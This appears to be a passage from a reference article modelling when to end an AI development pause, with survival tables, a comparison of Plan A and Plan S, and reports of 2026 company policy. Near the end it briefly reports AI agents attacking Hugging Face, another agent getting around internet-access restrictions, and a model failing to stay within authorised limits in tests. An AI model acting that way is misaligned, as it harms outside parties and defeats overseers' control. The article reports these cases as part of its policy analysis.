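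Binder's model of long-run survival can include this danger. The extension below is this reference's own, not Binder's. Suppose a pause fails at a rate of μ a year, and that failure leads at once to a deployment whose risk is δ higher than that of a planned deployment on the same date. The yearly gain in safety, αr, must now outweigh μδ as well as the background hazard, so waiting is worthwhile as long as

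αr > λ(1 − r) + μδ, which gives r* = (λ + μδ)/(λ + α).

The table again uses a 20% initial risk, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%, and it assumes that pauses fail at a rate of 9% a year.

| Extra risk if the pause fails (δ) | Acceptable risk (r*) | Best planned wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 30 years | 89.5% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.4% | 13 years | 85.5% |
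| 10 percentage points | 9.9% | 7 years | 82.6% |
| 20 percentage points | 18.8% | 7 months | 80.0% |

The risk that a pause will fail early doesn't by itself change the best date. If a failed pause adds no danger, people lose nothing by trying to wait, because the safety work they have done still counts when the pause ends. The chance of survival is lower, though, at 89.5% compared with 96.1% for a secure pause, because most fragile pauses would end before researchers had finished that work.

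If a failure of the pause would add 5 points (δ), people should plan to deploy after 13 years instead of 30, though the pause has only about a 31% chance of lasting that long. If only outright collapse, which has a 4% chance of happening each year, added the 5 points, the best wait would be 19 years. Deploying immediately is best only if a failure would add more than about 21 points.

Forethought's argument implies that δ would grow as the stockpile grew. If δ started at zero and rose by one point a year, the best wait would be about eight and a half years. That is somewhat shorter than the decade in *AI 2040*, but it depends on a growth rate that nobody has estimated. The calculation also assumes that deployment would immediately follow a broken deal. If rivals needed another year or two to finish their systems, they could do some safety work in that time.

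### The case for a longer halt

*AI 2040* also describes a Plan S, under which governments stop AI from becoming more capable but people can keep using existing systems. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to this plan and says it might even be better than Plan A, but expects a halt to collapse "within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Lifland argues that if a deal fell apart after three years, researchers would have done far more useful alignment work under Plan A than under Plan S, because better AI would have helped them.

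Plan S is simpler than Plan A, so it is harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep judging which new systems were safe, and one mistake could be fatal. Plan S would also avoid much of the extra danger from stockpiled chips if governments stopped building data centres as well.

The extension makes a rough comparison by assuming that Plan A allows safety progress of 10% a year but adds 5 points of risk if it fails, while Plan S allows only 5% a year and adds no risk. If both plans fail at a rate of 9% a year, the chance of survival is 85.5% under Plan A and 86.1% under Plan S, effectively a tie. Lifland's guess that a halt would be more likely to fail would favour Plan A. Doubt that AI can do much to help with alignment would be a reason to favour Plan S.

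Some researchers want to wait much longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances until development can continue without a risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. The halt would have no fixed end date. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

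This makes sense if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk started at 95% and fell by 2% a year, the best wait would be about 150 years under a secure ban. If the ban failed at a rate of 9% a year and failure added 5 percentage points to the risk, the best wait would still be about 64 years, but such a ban would have only a 0.3% chance of lasting that long. For people with these beliefs, making a ban durable would do far more good than choosing the right date to end it.

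A ban on large data centres might not be enough if researchers discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects this to happen and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research. Another replies that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. A third points out that if the American and Chinese governments both secretly had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Restricting publication might delay the discovery, but it would also remove the transparency that lets rivals check on each other.

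Another participant would restrict the chip supply and let research on algorithms continue, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Lifland accepts that if a deal were very unlikely to fail, a halt could be about as good as Plan A or better. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years because of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects.

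### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts with its model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The new policy also means that nobody will pause if the leading companies are level.

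OpenAI has paused some of its work, but only after safety failures. In August it announced it had stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it halted more of its work on its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

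These decisions show that a company can stop at short notice even in a race, but they gave researchers very little extra time. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, two weeks would lower a 20% risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. The benefit of such a pause comes from fixing the fault that caused it.

Amodei asked for more in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for "an extra year or two". At 10% a year, this would reduce a 20% risk to 18.1% after one year or 16.4% after two, compared with 7.4% after a decade. If researchers working with nearly finished systems could make progress at 50% a year, two years would achieve as much as that decade. Amodei's proposal relies on coordination between companies and governments, and METR's findings from October suggest that his company has not slowed down unilaterally.

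In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project moved towards domestic action first, suggesting that the United States might regulate its own companies before seeking a treaty. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer advanced American models to learn from.

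Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 52% if all three companies cut their research share from 50% to 10%, and to 68% if only one does.
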